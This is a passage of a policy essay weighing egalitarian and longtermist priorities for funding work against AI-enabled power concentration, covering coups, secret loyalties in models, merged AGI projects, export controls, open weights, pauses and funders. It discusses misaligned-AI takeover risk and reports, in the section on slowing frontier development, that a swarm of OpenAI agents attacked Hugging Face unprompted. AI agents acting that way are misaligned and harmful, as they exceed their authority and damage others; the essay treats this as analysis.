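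| AI access for poor countries | Wealth | High | Medium | Low |
| Published model specifications | Control of AI | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower protection | Control of AI | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Independent compliance audits | Control of AI | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Competition law | Wealth, control of AI | Medium | Medium | Medium |

Telic egalitarians would mostly agree with prioritarians, though they would also value shrinking the largest fortunes.

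None of these interventions ranks high with both prioritarians and longtermists. Longtermists mostly rank the coup safeguards high and the distributive measures low, while prioritarians mostly do the reverse. Relational egalitarians, however, rank military safeguards and collective bargaining equally high. A funder who is unsure between relational egalitarianism and longtermism therefore has a much easier choice than one who is unsure between prioritarianism and longtermism.

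The four measures that make companies easier to check are acceptable to everyone but are not a high priority on any of the three views. Even competition law, the only one of the four that prioritarians rank above low, would rank below another grant on each view taken separately. Safeguards on military AI do better, ranking high on two views and medium on the third.

Better drafting could raise some of these ranks. Illinois could protect everyone who works on frontier models, make the discovery of a secret loyalty a reportable incident even if it had hurt nobody, and require auditors to test the models themselves. Longtermists might then rank audits and whistleblower protection high. Relational egalitarians might too, if the law also covered governments and employers that used AI to control people. Prioritarians would still have little reason to fund either measure, because neither would make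 the poor much better off.

The choice of legislature also affects what such a grant could achieve. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would stop states from imposing new requirements on AI developers for risk transparency, independent audits and incident reports. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting more protective state laws stand. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to a three-year ban on state rules because "three years is a lifetime in AI". If the ban passed, a campaign to strengthen the Illinois audits could lose its value before the first audit took place.

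Stronger oversight can also shift power instead of reducing it. 80,000 Hours points out that giving a government more control over AI companies might prevent a coup by a company but make a coup by officials easier. It suggests writing contracts between governments and AI companies so that nobody gets too much influence. Longtermists and relational egalitarians would both have reason to prefer auditors who report to courts and legislatures as well as to the president.

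### Whether redistribution protects political power

Some low-ranked interventions could deserve a higher rank if reducing one kind of concentration also reduced another. 80,000 Hours argues that concentrated wealth and power grabs reinforce each other. As wealth becomes more concentrated, the richest people can more easily gain political influence and prepare a power grab, and someone who has seized a government or a leading company can then get much richer. Redistribution might therefore make a coup less likely.

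Redistribution could help prevent concentration of power by giving ordinary people the means to resist it. Someone with savings can afford to go on strike, sue an employer or spend a month protesting. Taxes also leave owners with less to spend on lobbying. Schmidt and Juijn's evidence on elite capture supports this argument, but redistribution could take effect too late to stop a coup by people who already controlled the best AI systems.

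A large tax on AI could have the opposite effect, by making the government depend on AI companies for its revenue. A public wealth fund that owned many kinds of assets in many countries would make the government less dependent on AI companies. But a president who controlled the fund could threaten to stop paying his opponents.

Redistribution also does little against a coup by someone who isn't especially rich. Taxing AI executives would not stop a general with obedient drones. If he promised to keep paying the dividends, some people might be less willing to resist.

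The link is therefore strongest for measures that give people property or rights that are hard to take away, such as personally owned voting shares or union seats on company boards. A longtermist could raise the scores for these measures from low to medium. Cash dividends would stay low without better evidence that they make democracies harder to overthrow.

### Whether preventing a coup protects the poor

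Preventing a coup could keep redistribution going. Suppose a democracy pays its poor citizens a yearly dividend that a coup would end, and the chance of a coup is 2% a year. Over twenty years, each person can expect 16.6 payments. Halving the risk to 1% raises this to 18.2, which is worth about as much as making every payment 10% larger. With no time limit, halving the risk doubles the expected number of payments from 50 to 100. Coup prevention is therefore worth much more to a prioritarian who counts future poor people equally than to one who mainly wants to help people who are poor now.

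The new rulers might keep paying, and 80,000 Hours accepts that rulers who felt completely secure would have less reason to torture dissidents or ban free speech.

But unchecked rulers have also made people as badly off as anyone can be. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979. Suppose a coup in the United States had a 10% chance of leading to the murder of a quarter of the population. It would then cause an expected 8.5 million deaths. The hypothetical $1 million grant, which lowers the chance of a coup by one in a million, would save 8.5 lives in expectation, at about $118,000 each.

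If a prioritarian could save a life for $5,000 by preventing malaria, the coup grant would have to be about 24 times as effective to compete on lives saved alone, lowering the chance of a coup by about one in 42,000. The best early grants could be that effective because so few people have worked on the problem, but nobody has shown that any grant is. The prioritarian would also have another reason to choose malaria prevention, because people who die of malaria are usually much poorer than Americans and have often lived far fewer years.

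The comparison would change if a coup in a rich country harmed poor people elsewhere. A new regime might cut off aid, block the export of medicines, or use its AI-run army abroad. A prioritarian who expected such a regime to dominate the world could rank coup prevention high. One who expected it to harm only its own people would still rank prevention low, because most of the world's poorest people live in other countries.

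## Finding interventions that one view favours and the other opposes

When a view ranks a grant low, the only loss from making it is that the money could have funded something better. The loss is larger when people who hold one view would fund an intervention that people who hold another would pay to stop. Most of these disputes are partly about facts, such as whether the intervention would concentrate power or spread it.

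### Merging AI development into one project

One proposal is to merge the leading western AI projects into one, probably under the American government. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, as *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes.

The main safety argument for merging is that companies racing each other neglect precautions. 80,000 Hours grants that a sole developer would face no competitive pressure to skimp on safety, and that bioweapons would be less dangerous if only one actor had the relevant capabilities.

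Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) gives three reasons why merging Western AGI projects would concentrate power. Fewer people outside the project would have the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. The project would have less reason to sell good AI services cheaply to the rest of the world. It would also work more closely with the government, since a president can give one project more attention than five. These changes would make it easier to install secret loyalties unnoticed.

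Forethought's best guess is that merging American AI projects would do more harm than good, though it calls the question very unclear. It expects China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying harder to steal American models, which would cancel much of the safety benefit. If the United States merged its projects to beat China, its leaders might also find it harder to pause at the crucial moment.

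Longtermists divide here according to how much they fear misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Suppose merging would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the risk of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. A longtermist should then support merging if they put the takeover risk above 15% and oppose it if they put the risk lower. At 10%, merging would remove two points of risk and add three, while at 50% it would remove ten and add three. If merging cut the takeover risk by only a twentieth, the threshold would be 60%.

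Researchers at Forethought put the risk from misalignment below 10%, and list this estimate among the reasons their guess could be wrong. A longtermist with a much higher estimate could accept concentration of power that the researchers reject, while sharing their values.

Relational egalitarians would mostly oppose a single project, because a few officials and executives would control systems that everyone else depended on. Prioritarians would object to the loss of cheap services, unless the project provided them for free.

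A different design could reduce the conflict. Forethought suggests a central project that does only the first stage of training and the safety tests. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Another option is to keep separate projects but require them to get a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments, though Forethought doesn't plan to continue that work.

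None of these designs would protect people as reliably as competition does. A competing company shares its products because it would otherwise lose customers. A rule would have to make a monopoly do the same, and a project with enormous power might ignore it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that an American national project would have to keep its lead, avoid losing control of its systems and prevent an authoritarian power grab, and that attempting all this may be unacceptably dangerous.

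Forethought thinks the choice between one project and several matters less than whether the chosen arrangement is done well or badly. A funder who is unsure about merging projects could therefore pay for work that would help in either case, such as finding ways to prevent secret loyalties.

### Restricting exports of AI chips

Training the most capable models takes huge numbers of advanced chips, so a country that can't buy them falls behind. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. He also wants stronger protection against the theft and unauthorised copying of models.

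Longtermists could support these controls because a larger lead gives the leader time to be careful. If American companies were twelve months ahead, they could spend nine of those months on safety and still finish first, whereas with a two-month lead they could hardly pause. But a larger lead helps only if the leader uses the time for safety. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would leave less time for safety research, make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety, and promote secrecy.

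Longtermists who fear permanent domination by one country have another reason to doubt export controls. Forethought concluded that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only by making a large effort to stop technology from spreading, and export controls could become part of that effort.

Egalitarians can object on behalf of the people left out. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* warns that people in countries unprepared for the AI transition could be left permanently irrelevant. *AI enabled coups will happen first in developing countries*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that countries that use frontier AI without producing it will become locked in to American or Chinese models. It also predicts that AI-driven concentration of power will appear in those countries first, because the safeguards that protect people in the producing countries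 don't reach them.

Another forum post, *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, disputes the reason for wanting an American lead. Amodei fears AI in the hands of an autocratic surveillance state, but he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely victims. The post argues that a government can be authoritarian at home without threatening other countries.

This reply weakens the military case for the controls but may strengthen an egalitarian one. If the Chinese government would use the chips mainly for surveillance, a relational egalitarian has reason to withhold them for the sake of Chinese citizens. If hospitals and small firms would use them, a prioritarian has reason to allow their export. The same chips can serve either purpose, so an exporter could only guess how they would be used.

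Narrower controls would remove part of the conflict. Governments could restrict the largest shipments to rival states while guaranteeing poor countries access to AI services. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties within and between countries. Guaranteed services might satisfy prioritarians, but they would satisfy relational egalitarians less, because the guarantee would last only as long as the supplier honoured it. Neither measure would help poor people in China.

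### Releasing model weights openly

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up some control, since it can no longer cut off the model's users. Konwinski (*Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, 2026) complains that the universities behind many AI breakthroughs can barely use the best systems built on them. He points out that the internet also began as an open research network, and that large telecom and computing companies had strong reasons to close it.

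This argument would persuade relational egalitarians and longtermists who mainly fear a monopoly. Longtermists who worry more about misuse would oppose open release of the most dangerous models. Suppose ten million people obtain a model that can help design a weapon, one in a million of them tries to cause a global catastrophe, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 10%. If only 10,000 people had access, with the same rates of attempts and success, it would be about 0.01%. Good defences could make both figures much smaller, but if the defences failed, the company couldn't take the weights back.

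80,000 Hours favours sharing the best capabilities widely whenever this is safe. That leaves open who decides what is safe, and a company that profits from keeping its models closed has an incentive to say that sharing them is unsafe.

One compromise is to give defenders early access to a model, so that they can repair software or prepare vaccines before its public release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models this early-access period. It subtracts a penalty for each year the public waits, and counts harm before release as well as after, because attackers might obtain similar capabilities elsewhere during that period.

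The calculation depends on whether defenders or attackers get ready faster. In the model, each side gains access at some average rate. If defenders with early access need six months on average and attackers without it need two years, after a one-year window there is an 86% chance that the defenders are ready and a 39% chance that the attackers have the capability anyway. If the defenders also needed two years, they would have only a 39% chance of being ready, and the public would have waited for much less protection.

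A short window is therefore a reasonable compromise for a model whose dangers defenders can fix quickly, but it would not settle the dispute over a model that could design a weapon that has no defence. A longtermist who feared such weapons would want to keep the model closed indefinitely, and a relational egalitarian would then ask who controlled the people who held it.

### Slowing frontier development

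In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

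Amodei thought that an extra year or two, if companies used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, though he was not asking them to stop training models. He also argued that society needs time to deliberate about how to use AI. Longtermists would value that time because people could create laws and institutions before anyone locked in a distribution of power, and relational egalitarians would value it because the people affected would have more say.

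The cost is that the benefits arrive later. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people who already exist. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and would have about 1,400 if a successful one cured ageing. If x is the chance that launching it immediately kills everyone, launching it gives people longer lives on average than never launching it when

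(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom argues that prioritarians should want superintelligence even sooner than this kind of average suggests. People who are poor, sick or old have less to lose from a gamble and more to gain, and many can't wait for better odds. A prioritarian who accepted this might think a long pause would seriously harm the worst off.

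However, this conclusion holds only if the poor receive the benefits, and Bostrom's paper sets aside most questions about who gains from AI. If a poor person had only a one in ten chance of getting the treatment and would otherwise live 40 more years, the acceptable risk in his comparison would fall from 97% to 77%. With a one in a hundred chance, it would fall to 25%. Prioritarians who expect a few owners to keep the benefits therefore have much less reason to hurry.

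Prioritarians may also disagree about who is worst off. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer adds little. This view gives extra weight to the young, who have the most to lose if a launch goes wrong, so it favours a much later launch. Bostrom rejects it because he thinks extra decades in restored health would be worth having at any age.

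Comparing launching now with never launching is little help in judging a one-year pause. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent all those deaths, a one-year pause would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many present lives as would be lost during it. A pause that lowered the risk by two points would therefore be worthwhile on both views. If it lowered the risk by only a tenth of a point, it would save an expected eight million present lives while 62 million were lost, but a longtermist might still favour it because it would make future people more likely to exist.

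Bostrom's more detailed models usually favour a delay of at most a few years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research reduces it at a moderate pace. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom's reasoning implies that older people should be more willing than young people to accept the risks of acceleration, but Häggström, who is 58, thinks the danger is too great and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65.

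#### When to pause, and who decides

People who want a pause also disagree about its timing. Bostrom prefers to move quickly to a system that could be deployed and then pause briefly, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches the opposite result in its main model. A month's pause at the start of the period in which AI becomes able to take over reduces cumulative hazard, the running total of risk, by 0.117, which makes avoiding a catastrophe about 12% more likely. The value of a month's pause falls the later it starts and becomes negative after about sixteen months, because by then the existing model is dangerous and little later risk remains to prevent. But if stronger models made safety research productive enough, a later pause could be better, as Bostrom expects.

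The way people bring about a pause affects concentration of power even more directly. Bostrom compares three ways:

- A leading company could use up some of its own lead. This needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up, but at present any lead is only a few months.
- A government could impose a moratorium. If it exempted national security, the work might move into the military, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup.
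- Governments could agree on a worldwide ban with inspections. This might avoid an advantage for any one army, but the system that enforced it could become totalitarian, and the ban might never end.

For a longtermist, the third option involves the same kind of trade-off as Forethought's world-government example, because enforcement makes survival more likely but might make the future worse.

Voluntary pacing could also protect the companies that propose it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Amodei's company is winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that costly rules would crush new companies and help established ones. It also says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture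 $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator, which would give Accenture a strong reason to please Anthropic.

To meet these objections, a public body could choose and pay the evaluators, and the strictest rules could apply only to companies training the most capable models. These changes would make pacing more acceptable to relational egalitarians and to longtermists who fear company coups. They would not satisfy a prioritarian who thinks that the poor will get the benefits and that each year of delay leads to millions of deaths.

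A pause has public support but powerful opponents. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. It also quotes the American Enterprise Institute's objection that a moratorium by one country would "empower bureaucracies" and help China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal and that China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". A funder should therefore weigh a campaign's chance of success as well as the value of the pause.

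### Giving governments more control

Governments could license AI companies, inspect their models, stop dangerous training or take over the companies. Relational egalitarians have good reason to want this where voters can remove the government, because nobody elects an AI company's chief executive. Longtermists who fear misaligned AI would also want someone to have the authority to stop a reckless company.

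But the same authority could help officials seize power, as 80,000 Hours warns. Suppose that over twenty years there is a 2% chance that company leaders seize a government and a 1% chance that officials use AI to make themselves dictators. If stronger government control halved the first risk and doubled the second, the total would still be 3%, and the funder's money would only have changed who was more likely to seize power.

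That change could still matter. A longtermist might think a general is more likely than an executive to keep power forever, or less likely. Relational egalitarians would ask who is already unaccountable. In countries without free and fair elections, more government control of AI companies would strengthen rulers whom voters can't remove.

The conflict is milder if the law gives officials the power to stop AI systems but not to use them. The law could let a regulator halt a training run, subject to court review, but not run the model or choose whose orders it follows. In the example, this might halve the risk from companies and leave the risk from officials at 1%, for a total of 2%. The limit on officials' power would be hard to maintain in a national emergency, when a president would have the most reason to demand the models.

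A regulator that only blocks technologies can still do harm. Amodei notes in a June 2026 essay that rules can reduce a technology's benefits as well as its dangers, and that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions. A longtermist might accept many mistaken refusals to prevent one catastrophe, while a prioritarian would count the harm to people who went without a treatment because of those refusals.

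### Paying people who have no political power

Egalitarians disagreed about a society that was rich but unfree, and a funder could face a similar disagreement in practice. Suppose a small group controls a country's AI systems and government, and a grant would help persuade the group to pay every resident a generous income. 80,000 Hours thinks AI might produce enough wealth for most people to live better than today's richest do, if the people in power allowed it.

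A prioritarian should take this grant very seriously. The regime exists whether or not it pays, and the payments could lift millions of people out of poverty. Refusing to help them because they lack political rights would keep them poor without gaining them those rights.

A longtermist might fear that the payments would make the regime last longer, since people with a good income have more to lose by resisting. If the payments reduced the regime's yearly chance of collapse from 3% to 1%, its expected lifetime would rise from about 33 years to 100. With more time, the regime could also finish automating its army and police, after which its subjects might never be able to remove it. A longtermist could then have reason to oppose the payments even though they made everyone living under the regime better off.

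Whether the two views disagree depends on when the payments start. If people can still refuse to give up their elections, the offer of a permanent income might persuade them to accept the loss. If nobody can remove the regime any more, the payments can't make it more permanent, so a longtermist would have no reason to oppose them. Between these points, nobody can be sure how much power people still have.

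Relational egalitarians would reject payment in exchange for political rights. They could still support it as relief, since helping dominated people doesn't require accepting their domination. So on payment, they would side with longtermists before lock-in and with prioritarians after it.

A better design would give people money without making them depend on the ruler. They could own shares in their own names, held in several countries, and receive the income while elections and courts still worked. The payments might then spread power as well as wealth. But a regime that wanted obedience would prefer a monthly payment it could stop, and a funder bargaining with it would have little influence over the terms.

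### How work against concentration can backfire

An intervention can also fail on both views by helping the people it was meant to restrain. 80,000 Hours warns of several ways this could happen. People who stand to gain from concentrated power might organise against safeguards once they noticed them. Research explaining exactly how a small group could seize a government might give such a group the idea, or show it how to succeed. If everyone thought that everyone else was planning to seize power, some might try to do it first.

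A scramble for power could start even if nobody wanted to rule. The heads of two AI companies might each prefer that neither controlled the government, but still prefer controlling it to living under the other. A public warning that one of them could soon take over would then give the other a reason to try to take over first. Similarly, Bostrom notes that campaigning for a pause could draw governments' attention to how useful AI would be to them, and so intensify their competition.

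These are plausible predictions rather than documented cases, and keeping quiet has its own risks. Legislators can't prohibit a method of seizing power, and citizens can't object to it, if they don't know about it. People who already want power may also need less help thinking of such methods than the public needs to recognise them.

80,000 Hours recommends three precautions. People who lack good judgement on such matters, or who have no one to give them good feedback, should probably work on something else. Those who do the work should use less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". They should also prefer work that is hard to misuse. Alignment audits and transparency measures are of little use to someone planning a coup, but a detailed account of how one could succeed might be very useful.

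These precautions don't fit every strategy for bringing egalitarians and longtermists together. Futerman's coalition would use public anger at AI companies to win stricter controls, and it is hard to arouse anger with unadversarial language. A funder who took these precautions would probably give up some popular support for a lower risk of provoking the most powerful people.

The advice also favours some grants over others. A funder could commission a study of how many loyal drones a coup would need and publish it in full, send it only to the officials who set military safeguards, or not commission it at all. Sending it privately would help plotters less, but the public would have to rely on officials who might themselves be the danger. Before paying for the study, the funder would have to decide which group was more likely to misuse it.

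## Testing whether the agreement is real

The claim that egalitarians and longtermists both give high priority to preventing power concentration is convenient for funders, because it means they don't have to choose between the two views. A funder can check the claim by asking how often the same option does well by two different standards, and then looking at what organisations on each side fund and demand.

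### Why one option is rarely best by two standards

In *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence*, Gregory Lewis imagines Oliver, who argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. When his friend says she mainly cares about human welfare, Oliver answers that the opera is best for that too. He could be right, but that would be a surprising coincidence, and he more likely says it because he is enthusiastic about opera.

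Lewis accepts that things good by one standard tend to be good by another. Kantians and utilitarians, for example, both condemn assault and praise charity. But the best options usually differ, as in tennis, where serving fast helps but the fastest servers are not the best players. This is partly because of trade-offs. Good runners tend to be good throwers, yet elite athletes train for one event at the expense of the other. Chance also plays a part, because only one option is best by the first standard while many are nearly as good, and one of those will probably do better by the second.

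Suppose a funder has 100 possible grants, and egalitarians and longtermists each score all of them. Both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is r, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the longtermists' favourite is on average 2.51 × r standard deviations above the egalitarians' mean score.

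| Correlation | Average egalitarian score of the longtermists' favourite | Percentile of that score | Chance it is in the egalitarians' top tenth | Chance it is also their favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50th | 10% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 89th | 49% | about 10% |
| 0.9 | 2.26 | 99th | 95% | about 50% |

With a correlation of 0.5, a shared first place is unlikely, and even a shared place in the top tenth has only a 50% chance.

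Choosing a grant at the 89th percentile can still mean a large loss if the scores have heavy tails, meaning a few grants do far more good than the rest. Suppose each standard deviation triples the good a grant does. The egalitarians' own favourite would do about 16 times as much good as a middling grant, while a grant at the 89th percentile would do about four times as much. An egalitarian who accepted the latter would give up three-quarters of what the money could have achieved. If each standard deviation multiplied the good by ten, the loss would be 94%.

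Lewis adds that heavy tails can make a shared winner more likely, because an exceptional option has fewer close rivals. He also thinks agreement is less surprising when there are few options. If the only choices are going to the opera and punching people in the face, the opera is better by many standards. So egalitarians and longtermists could easily pick the same cause from a list of ten and still pick different grants from a list of several hundred.

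### Why some agreement is to be expected

Egalitarians and longtermists both fear concentrated power partly because AI could let a few people do without everyone else's cooperation. Suppose a grant's score on each view is the sum of a shared part, which measures how far the grant keeps rulers and owners dependent on other people, and a part specific to that view. If the parts are independent and both views give the shared part the same weight, the correlation between the two scores equals the proportion of their variation that comes from the shared part. A correlation of 0.9 would therefore require the shared part to explain 90% of the variation, leaving only 10% for everything else, such as whether the money reaches poor people or whether a dictatorship would be permanent.

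Air pollution and climate change also share a cause, the burning of fossil fuels. Yet replacing coal with gas can cut air pollution about fifteenfold while only halving carbon emissions, and removing sulphur from diesel saves lives but does little for the climate. Someone who wanted only to prevent deaths from air pollution would therefore choose different projects from someone who wanted only to limit warming, though both would support closing a coal plant.

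Agreement may be weaker still once a funder has settled on power concentration. Scoring low, medium and high as 1, 2 and 3 gives a correlation of about −0.7 between the prioritarian and longtermist ratings of the eleven interventions that neither side opposes. That figure rests on rough judgements and probably exaggerates the conflict. People rarely list an intervention unless it does well on at least one view, and leaving out those that do badly on both lowers the correlation. Across all possible uses of the money, the correlation could well be positive.

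However, a robust choice doesn't have to be anyone's favourite. Lewis gives the example of a vegan diet. He is suspicious of the claim that it is best for animals, the environment, health and taste, but finds it quite believable that it is best for animals, generally better for the environment and health, and worse for taste. He also expects that what is best for one cause will usually be pretty good for another.

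A funder can do better than "pretty good" by searching from the start for grants that do well on both views. With 100 grants and a correlation of 0.5 between the two views' scores, the grant with the highest combined score is on average 2.17 standard deviations above the mean on each view, which is above the 98th percentile. If each standard deviation triples the good done, each side that accepts this grant gives up about 30% of the good its own favourite would do. It would give up 75% by accepting a grant with the average score of the other side's favourite. With a correlation of −0.5, the grant with the highest combined score would average only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean on each view.

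This argument supports compromise grants, but only weakly supports funding whatever longtermists or egalitarians already like best. A longtermist might reply that long-run effects are so hard to predict that a grant with solid evidence of other benefits is as good a choice as any. Lewis answers that a poverty programme's effects on the distant future are just as speculative, so someone still has to show that they are larger than those of work aimed directly at the future, and explain why reducing poverty is a better route to a good future than, say, improving animal welfare.

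### Signs of a convenient argument

Lewis thinks Oliver's argument could be correct even if he is biased, but that Oliver's friend should still discount what he tells her, much as someone unsure about God should allow for bias in a Christian apologist's case. Lewis also suggests that people can catch the mistake in themselves by checking whether accepting an important new consideration changes their choices, as it usually should. If their choices stay the same and they only find more reasons for them, they have probably fitted the new consideration to what they already wanted to do.

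Longtermists have some reason for suspicion here. 80,000 Hours points out that alignment audits reduce the risks of both AI takeover and human power grabs. This is probably true, but it also means that a researcher who already audits models for misalignment can adopt power concentration as a new priority without changing much of their work.

An egalitarian could do the same. The AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, has spent years criticising the dominance of large technology companies. A campaigner who already wanted to break up Google could cite the risk of permanent dictatorship as another reason without changing any demands.

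The AI Now Institute's record also supports the claim of agreement. *Artificial Power* (2025) repeats a conclusion from the institute's 2023 report that AI is fundamentally about the concentration of power in large technology companies. The institute did not get this view from longtermists. It treats artificial general intelligence as a mythology that serves the companies claiming to build it, and complains that people waste attention on the moral problems of hypothetical worlds. In November 2026 it was still publicising its chief AI scientist's attempt to separate real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Two groups that disagree this sharply about the technology are unlikely to both object to unaccountable control of it just to please each other. They may still want quite different remedies for the problem they agree on.

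### What each side pays for

A problem is neglected if it gets little money or attention for its size. Neglect usually makes extra money more valuable, because nobody has yet taken the best opportunities. 80,000 Hours knew of only a few dozen people working to reduce AI-enabled power concentration, even fewer of them full time. As of September 2025, it knew of one public grant round, worth $4 million, and said more money was available privately. By contrast, many people in governments, courts, universities and civil society work against milder kinds of concentrated power.

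The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to steer technology away from large-scale risks, offered up to $4 million for work on preventing AI from concentrating power. Its *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration* reports that it funded 13 projects, so the average grant was at most about $308,000. One recipient is building a model to forecast lock-in. Others are investigating AI companies' lobbying or working out how competition regulators should weigh national security.

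Longtermist organizations have since offered more money. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)* invited people who wanted to work on power concentration or AI-enabled coups to apply for funding, advice or practical help by February 1, 2026. Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* then sought applications in twelve areas by July 2, 2026. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months, and offered separate funding for people changing careers. One typical grant in each area would total $1.2 million to $24 million a year.

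Foundations concerned with fairness and democracy have far more to spend. In October 2025 ten of them, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, launched a coalition called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years. That averages $100 million a year, 25 times the Future of Life Institute's entire programme. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers' Influence* (2025) describes the foundations as trying to reduce developers' control over AI. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists the coalition's priorities as democracy, education, humanities and culture, labour and the economy, and security. However, much of the money will go to schools, artists and other causes that do little to limit anyone's power.

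Humanity AI's pooled fund announced its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* describes $500,000 each for ten organisations, including AI Now, the Distributed AI Research Institute and TechEquity. Another $3 million supports AI Civics, a project led by the research organisation Data & Society that will hold public discussions in libraries about how communities can direct the use of AI. Humanity AI set aside a further $10 million for an open call. Ford's descriptions of the grants mention labour, civil rights, journalism and under-resourced schools, but not coups, secret loyalties or the security of AI models.

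This difference affects where extra money would do the most good. Another $500,000 would be a small addition to the fairly large funding for journalism about AI companies, but it could be a noticeable share of all public funding for detecting secret loyalties. A longtermist would see that as a reason to fund detection. A prioritarian would care less that detection was neglected, because they would rank it low anyway.

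### What each side asks for

The table compares Longview's twelve areas with Humanity AI's priorities and first grants, and with what AI Now argues for. "Yes" means both sides want broadly the same kind of work, and "partly" means they want related work with different aims.

| Longview's area | Nearest equivalent on the other side | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research on extreme concentration | None | No |
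| Monitoring governments and AI companies | Training and support for journalists | Yes |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | None | No |
| AI companies' own policies | General accountability for AI developers | Partly |
| AI that follows the law | None | No |
| Oversight of AI in government | AI Now's research on AI's effects on government | Yes |
| Misuse of autonomous weapons | None | No |
| AI-enabled mass surveillance | Civil liberties advocacy | Yes |
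| Political economy, including tax and redistribution | Labour and economy grants | Yes |
| AI tools to inform citizens | AI Civics | Partly |
| More computing power in democracies | AI Now rejects the expansion of large-scale AI | Opposed |
| Building a field of specialists | None | No |

Four of the twelve areas clearly overlap, two partly overlap, five have no equivalent, and one is in dispute. Another reader might classify a row or two differently, but would still find no equivalent for the technical safeguards against coups. In the other direction, only two of Humanity AI's five priorities, democracy and labour, clearly match something Longview Philanthropy wants. Both mention security, but for Humanity AI it includes driverless cars and automated loan decisions, while Longview worries about people seizing control of an army's AI systems.

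The two sides may also want different projects where their areas overlap. Longview asks for work on the specific problem of extreme power concentration, "rather than adjacent issues like AI safety or existing inequalities". Its political economy area includes new systems of taxation and redistribution, but mainly because a society that manages mass unemployment well should be better able to resist despotism. Longview also tells applicants not to fixate on what AI can do in mid-2026. A study of how today's hiring software treats poor job applicants might suit Humanity AI very well but have little chance with Longview.

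The Future of Life Institute was more open to egalitarian projects. Its call for proposals included income redistribution and "public AI", AI developed under greater public control. It also funded a system that lets publishers keep control of their data and charge AI companies for each query, which fits Humanity AI's aim of protecting creators' work. But it warned that it would probably reject projects that dismissed the rapid growth in AI's abilities. An applicant who shared AI Now's view that AI often doesn't work could easily be rejected for that reason.

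Some organisations have made the same demand in public. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) presents a letter urging Congress to protect workers in federal AI law. The letter warns that employers' use of AI could endanger workers' rights and expose them to discrimination. The Future of Life Institute and Oxfam America, part of the anti-poverty charity Oxfam, had both signed by May 7, 2026. Signing takes almost no effort, so this shows that both organisations approve of the demand, but not that both give it high priority. The Future of Life Institute could support the letter and still spend all its money on something else.

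Agreement is also easier when both sides have something to defend. AI Now and the public employees' union AFSCME signed a letter, published by the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, asking Senate leaders to reject the Great American AI Act. The signatories say the bill would override state protections, and they want federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed. Longtermists who value the Illinois audits have reason to want this too. Egalitarians could then use state laws to protect workers while longtermists used them to inspect AI companies, and neither would have to support the other's bill.

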